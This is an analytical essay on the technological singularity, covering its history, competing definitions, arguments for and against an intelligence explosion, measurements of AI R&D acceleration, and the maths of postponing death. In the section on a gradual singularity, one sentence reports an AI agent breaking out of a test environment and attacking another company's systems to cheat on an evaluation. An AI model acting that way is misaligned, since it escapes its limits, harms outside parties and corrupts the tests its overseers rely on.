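# The technological singularity, the postponement of death, and the boundary between humans and machines

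## What the singularity hypothesis claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which machines more intelligent than people drive technological progress so fast that human life changes beyond present understanding. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that such a period is coming. Its best-known supporters expect it within this century. They say that ageing will become treatable, that people will merge with their machines, and that a mind may continue after its body dies. Critics doubt the predicted acceleration, the medical claims, or the philosophy of mind behind the hypothesis, and some regard the whole expectation as a religious belief expressed in technical terms.

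### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The first known use of "singularity" in this sense is in an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician and pioneer of electronic computing who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann* (1958), his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam does not mention thinking machines in this sentence, which comes directly after an account of von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop caring about science.

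In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is no longer well-behaved. The simplest example is 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. Near an "essential" singularity, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so knowing roughly where you are barely helps you predict the function's value. It is unclear whether Ulam had the technical sense in mind, but the word has been associated with both unlimited growth and the loss of predictability ever since.

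The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the hypothesis in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses everything the cleverest person can do intellectually. He wrote that human survival depended on building one early, and guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Because designing machines is an intellectual task, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought one would more likely than not exist before the year 2000. The usual term today is superintelligence, meaning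 an AI that far surpasses the best humans at practically every intellectual task.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, combined Ulam's word with Good's argument, first in a short piece for *Omni* magazine in 1983 and then at a NASA symposium ten years later. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. He thought von Neumann had still been describing ordinary progress, which alone would produce only "a glut of technical riches". Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, any of which would be enough: computers that wake up, networks that wake up together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the pair counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence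 arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window that has about four years left.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. (The same chapter presents Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann as a direct quotation, as many later writers have done.) Kurzweil's dates have hardly changed. On the radio programme Science Friday, he traced the first to a 1999 forecast that by 2029 a computer would be able to do basically anything a human can. The test is a version of Alan Turing's, in which a machine must be indistinguishable from a person in written conversation. Kurzweil has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under stricter rules than usual. The second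 date is 2045. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil writes that by then people will have joined their brains to computers in the cloud and multiplied their intelligence millions of times over. He now uses "singularity" in his books to mean this merger.

### Three meanings of one word

In less than fifty years, then, "singularity" had come to stand for at least three different claims.

One is that change accelerates steadily. Kurzweil's version, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, holds that each advance in information technology makes the next one easier, and that the overall rate of innovation doubles every decade. The arithmetic is worth doing once. Ten doublings in a century multiply the rate by 1,024, so the twenty-first century should bring about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth. Kurzweil puts it at some 20,000 years' worth, measured at the speed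 of the year 2000. Everything in that figure comes from the assumed doubling. And nothing in it becomes infinite: an exponential curve has a finite height at every date, and Kurzweil says plainly that the word is a metaphor. (There are models in which growth does go to infinity on a definite date, and they need stronger assumptions.)

The intelligence explosion is a different claim, about a mechanism in which AI systems design better AI systems, each faster or more capable than the last. This mechanism doesn't depend on a long historical trend, so it could begin even in a decade when no other technology was advancing.

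Vinge also described the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded". He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human mind sped up, perhaps a million times, which would be formidable but still recognisable. He suspected that strong superhumanity would be as far beyond this as a person is beyond a dog with a very fast brain. Such a dog might think for a thousand years without reaching one human insight. If that comparison is right, people cannot work out what a superintelligence will do by imagining themselves in its place.

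Each of these claims can be true without the other two, as three imaginary histories of a computer chip company show. In the first, human engineers double the power of a chip in two years, then in eighteen months, then in twelve, always on a published schedule. Change is accelerating, but no machine has designed its own successor, and customers know years ahead what they will be able to buy. In the second, the company's design software rewrites itself through thirty generations in a weekend, becomes far more intelligent than its makers, and stops at a limit they had calculated beforehand. This is Good's loop, but new factories still take three years to build, so technology outside the server room develops at its old pace and the forecasts hold. In the third, after decades of flat progress, the company switches on a single machine more intelligent than any person. It cannot improve its own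 design and invents very little, so there is no acceleration or explosion, but prediction fails because governments begin to take the machine's advice and nobody can say what it will advise next.

The meanings can even conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil extends trend lines past the arrival of superhuman machines, the point at which, according to Vinge, trend lines become useless. Evidence for one claim therefore does not carry over to the others. A chart of falling computer prices, for example, supports only the first.

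The horizon is the hardest of the three to defend in its strong form. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, a record of an online debate about Vinge's essay, one participant granted that people might be like ants beside the new intelligences, but argued that some of the intelligences' behaviour would still be predictable, perhaps from general principles of selection and evolution. That seems right, since we can know that a mind needs energy without knowing what it is thinking. Kurzweil weakens the claim in another way, by making the horizon relative to the observer. He holds that the change is incomprehensible at the present level of human intelligence, but that people will improve their own minds quickly enough to keep up.

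### A moment or a gradual transition

Vinge expected the singularity to be abrupt, faster than any earlier technical revolution and probably a surprise even to the researchers who set it off. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses the same name for nearly the opposite. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he announced that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the surface around a black hole from which nothing returns, and takeoff is the field's word for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yet Altman expects people to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes through the 2030s. "The singularity happens bit by bit," he wrote, and wonders become routine. He describes progress as one smooth curve that looks vertical to anyone facing forwards and flat to anyone looking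 back.

If "singularity" means accelerating change, it can hardly involve a break in the curve. A pure exponential has no special point at which it "takes off", because it looks the same everywhere; moving along it by one doubling time has the same effect as doubling the numbers on the vertical axis. In 2005 Kurzweil thought that technology was just reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable and then explosive; in 2024 he placed the entry into the steep part in the early 2020s. Each generation can expect to find the knee in about its own time. Kurzweil also argues that in computing the growth rate itself is rising. A curve of that kind does steepen in a real sense, but it still has no break.

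An intelligence explosion could more plausibly have a threshold, the point at which AI systems can improve themselves with no human help. Even so, the approach to it may be gradual. Altman called the use of AI tools in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and conceded that it was different from a system rewriting its own code unaided. There are many cases between these two, in which people do a smaller and smaller share of the work. The horizon recedes as people approach it, provided that they adapt as fast as the world changes. Vinge's version is the exception, since machines that think a million times faster than people would give them no time to adapt.

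A gradual singularity is a coherent idea, but nobody can say when it has arrived. In July 2026 Altman told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company's systems in order to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk agreed with Altman. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed because the agent had been pursuing a task that people gave it and OpenAI could still shut it down. Jackson would want to see an AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself. By December Altman was placing humanity "on the eve of the singularity", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*. If progress follows a smooth curve, no point on it settles which of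 Altman's statements is correct. It is better to ask how fast research is advancing. Altman imagines AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month, and people can measure that at least roughly and find out if it is false.

"Gentle" also conflates the pace of the change with its outcome, although a slow transition can still end badly. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Altman's essay was meant to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

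### From runaway progress to the defeat of death

Advocates of the singularity expect it to transform biology, culture and society together, however it arrives. Kurzweil writes of changes to every institution "from sexuality to spirituality", and expects no distinction to remain between human and machine. Vinge foresaw mass technological unemployment and, further off, minds that people could copy, merge and resize, which would unsettle an ethics that assumes selves are separate and lasting. Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and societies to negotiate a new social contract over decades. The argument for such broad change is that people use intelligence to make everything else, so a large increase in it should advance every field at once. That holds only where a lack of intelligence limits progress, and cleverer machines help less in fields short of time, raw materials or political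 consent.

Death is where the broad claim becomes personal. The argument that the singularity will defeat it has four steps:

1. Technological progress runs away.
2. Medicine speeds up along with the rest of technology.
3. Doctors learn to repair ageing bodies as fast as they decay, or engineers learn to move minds into machines.
4. The one who survives is the same person, with a life worth having.

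Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. Computers might improve enormously while trials of a drug against ageing still took decades, because researchers would have to wait for the patients to grow old to learn whether it worked. The third step is more likely to hold than it first appears, since it can succeed by either of two routes. The fourth is harder on one of those routes than on the other. Few people doubt that a patient with a repaired heart is the same patient, but many doubt that a computer running a copy of the patient's brain would be. Because the conclusion requires all four steps, someone who gave each a four-in-five chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the conclusion about a two-in-five chance.

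Advocates disagree about how much of a singularity is required for the argument that death can be postponed. Vinge places the conquest of death after the singularity, among the most extravagant hopes for a world already transformed by superhuman minds. Kurzweil expects people to defeat bodily ageing first and then bring on the singularity by augmenting their brains, and he gives dates for these steps. In his account, steadily accelerating progress, perhaps with the help of very capable AI, is enough to defeat ageing, so the argument could succeed even if no intelligence explosion ever took place.

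### Three ways of pushing back death

"Defeating death" can mean three things, which differ greatly in scale. Demographers measure the risk of death with the hazard, the chance of dying within a year at a given age. In adults, the hazard doubles about every eight years, a pattern called the Gompertz law.

The modest achievement is to postpone death. Suppose a treatment halved the risk of death at every adult age. Because that risk doubles every eight years, a treated person of 70 would face the same risk as an untreated person of 62. This would be an enormous medical success, worth about eight years of life, but the risk would still rise with age and treated people would still die.

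Ending death from ageing would be a far bigger change. Accidents, infections and murder would still kill people, but their risk of dying each year would no longer rise with age. If that risk stayed at one in 2,000, about that of a young adult in a safe country, people would live another 2,000 years on average. Half would die within about 1,400 years, and fewer than one in a hundred would reach 10,000.

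The most radical possibility is surviving the destruction of the body through a computer emulation of the brain, with copies stored in several places. A person killed in a car crash would then lose only the memories formed since the last backup. But computers fail, owners stop paying for them, and a war or an error in shared software can destroy every copy at once. Any constant risk of death, however small, makes death certain eventually. A person could have a chance of living for ever only if the risk kept shrinking fast enough for the sum of all future risks to be finite. If the risk started at one in 2,000 a year and fell steadily, halving every century for ever, the chance of never dying would be about 93 per cent. Nothing known in physics or politics gives reason to expect such a decline, which would have to continue even after the stars had burned out.

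None of the three is immortality, and the more careful advocates acknowledge this. Kurzweil writes that people will be able to live as long as they want, "a subtly different statement from saying we will live forever". Vinge used the word immortality but immediately qualified it as a lifetime no longer than people can make the universe last. Vinge also saw a problem that backups would not solve, which is that a mind of fixed capacity would, after a few thousand years, resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. To avoid that, it would have to keep growing, and Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling so vast a mind could have for the one it had started as.

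## Would technological progress run away?

The case for defeating death begins with runaway technological progress, and Kurzweil's evidence for that is historical. He set out the law of accelerating returns in 1999 and expanded on it in a 2001 essay. It covers far more than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil argues that biological evolution, and then technology as a whole, sped up exponentially.

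He gives a simple model in which the power of computers is proportional to what people know about building them, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the power of the computers already in use. These assumptions give exponential growth. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, the growth rate rises too, and computing power follows a double exponential, a curve whose exponent also grows exponentially.

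### S-curves

Critics reply that real growth curves flatten. Bacteria in a dish double at a steady rate until food runs short, then their numbers level off, forming an S-shaped curve. The standard equation for such a curve, the logistic, multiplies exponential growth by the fraction of the ceiling still unused. Growth is therefore still 99 per cent of the exponential rate at one per cent of the ceiling, and 90 per cent at ten per cent. An observer early on the curve can hardly tell that a ceiling exists, let alone how high it is. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who works with such curves, raised this objection to the singularity in 2012. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites him in warning that people who extrapolate from a period of accelerating growth risk overlooking how often such periods end.

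Kurzweil agrees that single technologies level off. Fisher and Severini (2025) explain in *Making AI Inevitable* that he expects each one to rise, level off and give way to another, so that technology as a whole advances by "a cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the one before. Vacuum tubes gave way to transistors, and single transistors to integrated circuits. The disagreement is therefore about whether a successor will always turn up in time. A list of past successors is only weak evidence that it will, because the list leaves out any technology that hasn't yet needed replacing.

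The idea is also older than computers. Fisher and Severini recall that in 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

The law of accelerating returns needs a reason why the next curve must come. Good's loop, in which machines design better machines, would provide one.

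### Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's idea into a formal argument. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
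2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which makes the argument more cautious than most predictions of a singularity. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research.

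Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and a close enough simulation would behave intelligently. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should produce it faster. The premise could fail if nonphysical processes help to steer human behaviour, which Chalmers thinks unlikely but does not rule out. He defines intelligence here by behaviour alone, so the argument does not depend on whether the machine is conscious. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

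The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Some ways of producing intelligence leave little room for improvement. People have long produced human-level intelligence by sexual reproduction, but, as Chalmers notes, getting better at sex does not make their children more intelligent. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because a more accurate copy of a brain would not be more intelligent than the original. But programmers can improve almost any program, and a learning algorithm that had produced a human-level system would probably produce a better one with further work.

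The explosion in Chalmers's argument comes from the third premise, which adds a condition to Good's loop. Each machine must exceed its designer in intelligence by at least the margin by which the first AI+ exceeded its own, so that the series eventually reaches AI++. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The outcome depends heavily on this assumption. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, a hundred generations multiply intelligence by nearly 14,000. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, intelligence rises by only 21 per cent in total, however many generations follow.

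Chalmers's direct evidence for the thesis is thin. He points to Alan Turing, whose design ability exceeded an average person's by a relatively small amount, yet who could design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects that this is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He also notes that the argument shifts between design ability and intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but did not design computers.

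Chalmers's conclusion would still follow if his thesis held for only one kind of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. He also doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. It is enough for one ability to amplify itself, as programming skill might, and for the abilities people care about to rise with it. This version is easier to defend, but it also allows for an explosion that improves some abilities more than others. Chalmers finds it plausible that scientific ability would rise with a self-amplifying ability, but he is less sure about wisdom or the capacity to be happy.

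### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and many advocates expect much faster growth. In one model by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Thorstad argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect less growth.

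One reason progress might not run away is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s, it yielded fewer than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad says that replacing human researchers with machines would not solve this problem, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

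The best reply also comes from the semiconductor figures. Chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law through those decades because companies added labour and capital fast enough to offset falling research productivity. The number of human researchers grows slowly, but AI researchers are software and can be copied quickly, so an advance in AI can produce both better researchers and more of them. Whether progress runs away depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of the problems.

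Bottlenecks are another reason. If machines speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the remaining tenth stays as it was, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad suggests that the slow part could include mining materials, building factories and generating power. Such a limit can still leave room for a great deal of change. Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical analysis of such feedback loops, that a steady tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of human-only progress every year, along with many of the dangers of an explosion.

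Physics also limits progress. The best chips already use transistors only about ten times the width of an atom, and circuits overheat if too much energy passes through them. Chalmers accepts that physical law rules out infinite speed or intelligence, so he and Thorstad disagree only about how high the limits are. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near them. If AI levelled off at a million times human ability, its progress would follow an S-curve, but the difference between that and unending growth would matter little to people living through the steep part.

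Thorstad's last reason is that capability grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence had grown as fast as the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

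This argument depends on a questionable choice of scale. Ord observes that Elo, the chess rating system, is logarithmic. An extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, wherever the player starts, so progress that is linear in points is exponential in odds. Nobody has established whether points or odds are the natural measure of ability. Ord's point is a weaker reply to Thorstad on weather forecasting, because people care directly about how many days ahead a forecast is reliable.

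### How growth becomes infinite

Economists often write the rate at which capability grows as kA^r, where A is the level of capability, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. Capability grows linearly if r is 0 and exponentially if r is 1. If r is above 1, the model has a finite-time singularity, meaning that capability passes every finite level before a definite date.

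Even with diminishing returns, r can exceed 1. In a standard model of economic growth, λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, and the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A, then r = 1 + λ − β, so an explosion is possible whenever λ is greater than β.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from earlier work, for illustration only, which gives r = 1.39 and an explosion. But in the version of the model that Ord presents, λ cannot exceed 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. Setting λ to 1 and keeping β at 1.01 gives r = 0.99, too low even for exponential growth. Measurements of AI capability are far too rough to settle a difference like that.

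It is easiest to understand r from the time each doubling takes. In the table below, capability starts at 2 and the constants are set so that the first doubling always takes a year.

| Doubling | Growth rate kA (r = 1) | Growth rate kA log A | Growth rate kA² (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 12 months | 7.0 months | 6 months |
| 3rd | 12 months | 5.0 months | 3 months |
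| 4th | 12 months | 3.9 months | 1.5 months |
| 10th | 12 months | 1.7 months | 0.02 months |
| Time for all doublings | infinite | infinite | 24 months |

At r = 2, doubling the capability quadruples its rate of growth, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take 6, 3, 1.5 and so on. The total never exceeds 24 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

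The middle column shows the case that the formula kA^r doesn't cover. With a growth rate of kA log A, the percentage growth rate is proportional to log A. This rises past every fixed value as A rises, so capability eventually overtakes any exponential. But log A increases by only the same fixed amount with each doubling. The time for the nth doubling is roughly proportional to 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit even though its terms shrink towards zero, so infinitely many doublings cannot fit into a finite time. The first thousand take about ten years and the first million about twenty. After t years capability is 2 to the power 2^t, which soon becomes enormous but always remains finite.

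This is the double exponential of Kurzweil's law. Ord found that, in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil had preferred A log A to the explosive formulas because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

All these equations model improvement as continuous, as though a system became slightly better at every instant and used each gain immediately. In practice, improvement comes in rounds. Researchers, human or artificial, design a system, train it, test it and set it to work on the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and proves that a singularity is impossible unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

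Capability will not become infinite in a finite time if every round of improvement takes equally long. Suppose capability starts at 1 and each round takes two years. If each round doubles capability, it reaches 32 after ten years and 1,024 after twenty. More productive rounds will not produce a singularity either. If the first round doubles capability and each later round squares it, it reaches 65,536 after ten years and a number with 155 digits after twenty. That is still finite, because a finite number of rounds has each added a finite amount.

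Now suppose each round takes half as long as the last. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, gave an example of this in 1985, in which computers design faster computers and so work faster themselves. If capability doubles at each round, it reaches 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half. The twentieth round ends two minutes before the end of the fourth year, with capability above a million, and infinitely many rounds fit into those last two minutes. The size of each gain then hardly matters, because capability would pass every finite number before the end of the fourth year even if each round added only 1.

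The rounds must also shrink quickly enough. If they took one year, then half a year, then a third, and so on, the total time would grow without limit, as it does for the doublings in the A log A column, and there would be no singularity.

In the twentieth round of the halving example, the machines have two minutes to design, train and test a successor. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Changing the software around a model may take seconds, but a better method for the main stage of training takes months, and a new way of printing chips can take decades. Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a model in which any fixed delay between improving a system and putting it to use prevents a singularity.

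Progress would still be fast with a minimum generation time. If no round in the halving example could take less than a week, the rounds would stop getting shorter after the seventh, just before the four-year mark. Capability would then double every week, an ordinary exponential growth rate that would multiply it about 4.5 quadrillion times in a year. In Ord's sketch of an intelligence explosion, growth starts at the pace of human research, speeds up as machines take over and rounds get shorter, settles into a faster exponential, and finally levels off. While growth is speeding up, a company might see gains of 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after. That is faster than exponential growth, but the pattern could continue for ever without reaching infinity.

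### The population curve that ended in November 2026

The predicted date of one famous finite-time singularity has already passed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola, the kind of curve that r = 2 produces, to two thousand years of world population. Li and colleagues recount that the curve went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population that day was a little over eight billion.

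The curve had fit the data well for a long time. On a simple hyperbola, the population multiplied by the number of years remaining is constant. Thorstad gives the population as 1.6 billion in 1900 and 4 billion in 1975. Multiplying these by the 127 and 52 years then remaining gives 203 billion and 208 billion, so the curve was still close fifteen years after its publication. In November 2022, with four years remaining, the curve gives a population of about 50 billion, but the actual population was 8 billion.

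The curve was based on a real mechanism. More people had more ideas, better technology fed more people, and over most of history the growth rate rose with population. This feedback loop weakened when families in richer societies chose to have fewer children, which no one could have predicted from the earlier population figures alone. By 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100. Ord's condition also rules out the singularity in advance, because human generations take decades and cannot shrink towards zero.

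The failure is therefore a reason to distrust dates that people get by extending a curve, even one that has fit the data closely for a long time. Feedback loops may still be real, and hyperbolic growth may still last long enough to transform the world. But the date would be hard to predict even with a perfect model. Li and colleagues study a version of the intelligence explosion in which improvements arrive at random times. They prove that someone who knew every parameter exactly would face the same proportional uncertainty about the time left, however short that time was.

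### Measurements of AI progress

Researchers can now measure parts of the loop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the time horizon of AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. They also found that it reaches up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

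A doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten each year. That is extremely fast, but growth with a constant doubling time is exponential and never becomes infinite. Ord compares the measure to an engineer's mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when a machine stops making mistakes. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kind of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

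METR has found weaknesses of this sort in tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, but the staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Choosing a promising direction for research is much harder to reward. Chalmers's second version of the argument allows for this lopsided growth, in which one ability takes off and others follow only as far as they depend on it.

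The most direct evidence on the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It estimated that Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of earlier progress in one. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it.

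These numbers are less certain than they look. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the speed-up extends to messier work.

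Still, a speed-up of this size bears on Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI research, divides the loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The second link could fail because researchers also need computers to run experiments, and extra labour helps little if it has to wait for them. Davidson argues that a doubling of the pace through extra labour rules out the strongest claims about such bottlenecks, though a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. He became much more confident that AI will soon do all the work of AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

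Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the same findings with more alarm. By what he called a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement (RSI) may be less than a year away. Davidson's caution seems better founded. A single doubling of the pace is equally consistent with the start of an explosion and a one-off rise to a faster exponential, and Ord's analysis shows that growth over a limited period is not enough to tell them apart. It would help to know how much each further gain in capability speeds up research and how far companies can shorten a generation. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times.

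Tests on ordinary work suggest that much of the loop still depends on people. The research group Epoch AI tests models on jobs its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the output by the standards it applies to people. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put Fable 5.2 at 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra at 65, and found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings, so a person may still have to make the work usable even when a model earns most of the marks.

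These measurements support accelerating change more than the other two meanings of "singularity", at least within AI research. The evidence for an intelligence explosion is partial. AI systems already help to build better AI systems, faster than people did alone, but people still choose much of the direction and judge the results, and nobody has observed this cycle continue without them. The measurements so far provide no support for Vinge's horizon. METR's plot has become much steeper than most people expected, but new models have stayed close enough to its trend line for forecasters to keep using it.

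## Longevity escape velocity

Longevity escape velocity is the rate of medical progress at which remaining life expectancy stops falling as a person gets older. No single treatment would have to stop ageing permanently, because each would only need to keep a patient alive until the next one arrived. Runaway technological progress would postpone death only if it extended to medicine.

In *Escape Velocity* (2004), the British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey compared an ageing person to someone who jumps off a cliff with jets pushing upwards. Weak jets delay the landing, but jets stronger than gravity carry the jumper away from the ground. Thrust represents the yearly fall in the risk of death at each age, and de Grey set the threshold for escape at about 10 per cent a year.

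He thought medicine could reach that point through rejuvenation therapies, which repair age-related damage rather than merely slow it. If the first therapies lengthened healthy life by 30 per cent, they would give their users about 20 more years. Researchers could use those years to develop a second generation that added another 30 per cent, and so on.

A milder form of longevity escape velocity has already happened, with new treatments arriving in time to deal with each successive threat. Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, imagines a child of the 1950s who is saved by the new polio vaccine, takes statins for high cholesterol in the 2000s, and therefore lives to receive a new cancer treatment in the 2020s. But all three treatments targeted particular diseases, and the patient's risk of dying from everything else kept rising.

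### What life expectancy measures

Much of the confusion about escape velocity comes from the term "life expectancy", which can refer to several different numbers.

The life expectancy reported in the news is usually period life expectancy at birth. Demographers take one year's death rates at every age and work out how long a baby would live, on average, if those rates never changed. A girl born in 2026 will turn 80 in 2106, but the calculation uses the death rate of today's 80-year-olds. Cohort life expectancy is based on the death rates that people born in a given year actually experience as they age. It is a better measure of how long people live, but it remains partly a forecast until everyone in the cohort has died.

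Escape velocity concerns remaining life expectancy. 24 Канал's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the debate, takes an example from an American life table, in which a man of 60 can expect another 21.79 years and a man of 61 another 21.04. These are period figures, which assume no further medical progress. Even so, a man who lives from 60 to 61 loses only nine months of remaining life expectancy, because the average at 60 includes men who die before 61.

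The maximum documented human lifespan is 122 years, reached by Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997. Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *Will we ever achieve immortality?* that nobody has passed 120 since, although life expectancy has roughly doubled in 150 years.

The record could also rise without any progress against ageing. Pearce and Raftery (2021), in *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections*, found that the risk of death appears to stop rising at about 110, after which roughly half of the survivors die each year. They estimated that every doubling of the number of people who reach 110 adds about 11 months to the expected record. They also estimated a more than 99 per cent chance that someone will break Calment's record by 2100, and a 13 per cent chance that someone will reach 130 by then. A 125-year-old in 2090 would therefore not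 show that medicine had reached escape velocity.

### Deriving the threshold

De Grey's threshold follows from the Gompertz law. Suppose the hazard rises with age at a rate b, and medicine lowers it at every age at a rate r. Someone whose hazard is now h will be s years older in s years, which multiplies the hazard by e^(bs), but will also benefit from s years of progress, which divides it by e^(rs). The hazard will then be

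h × e^((b−r)s).

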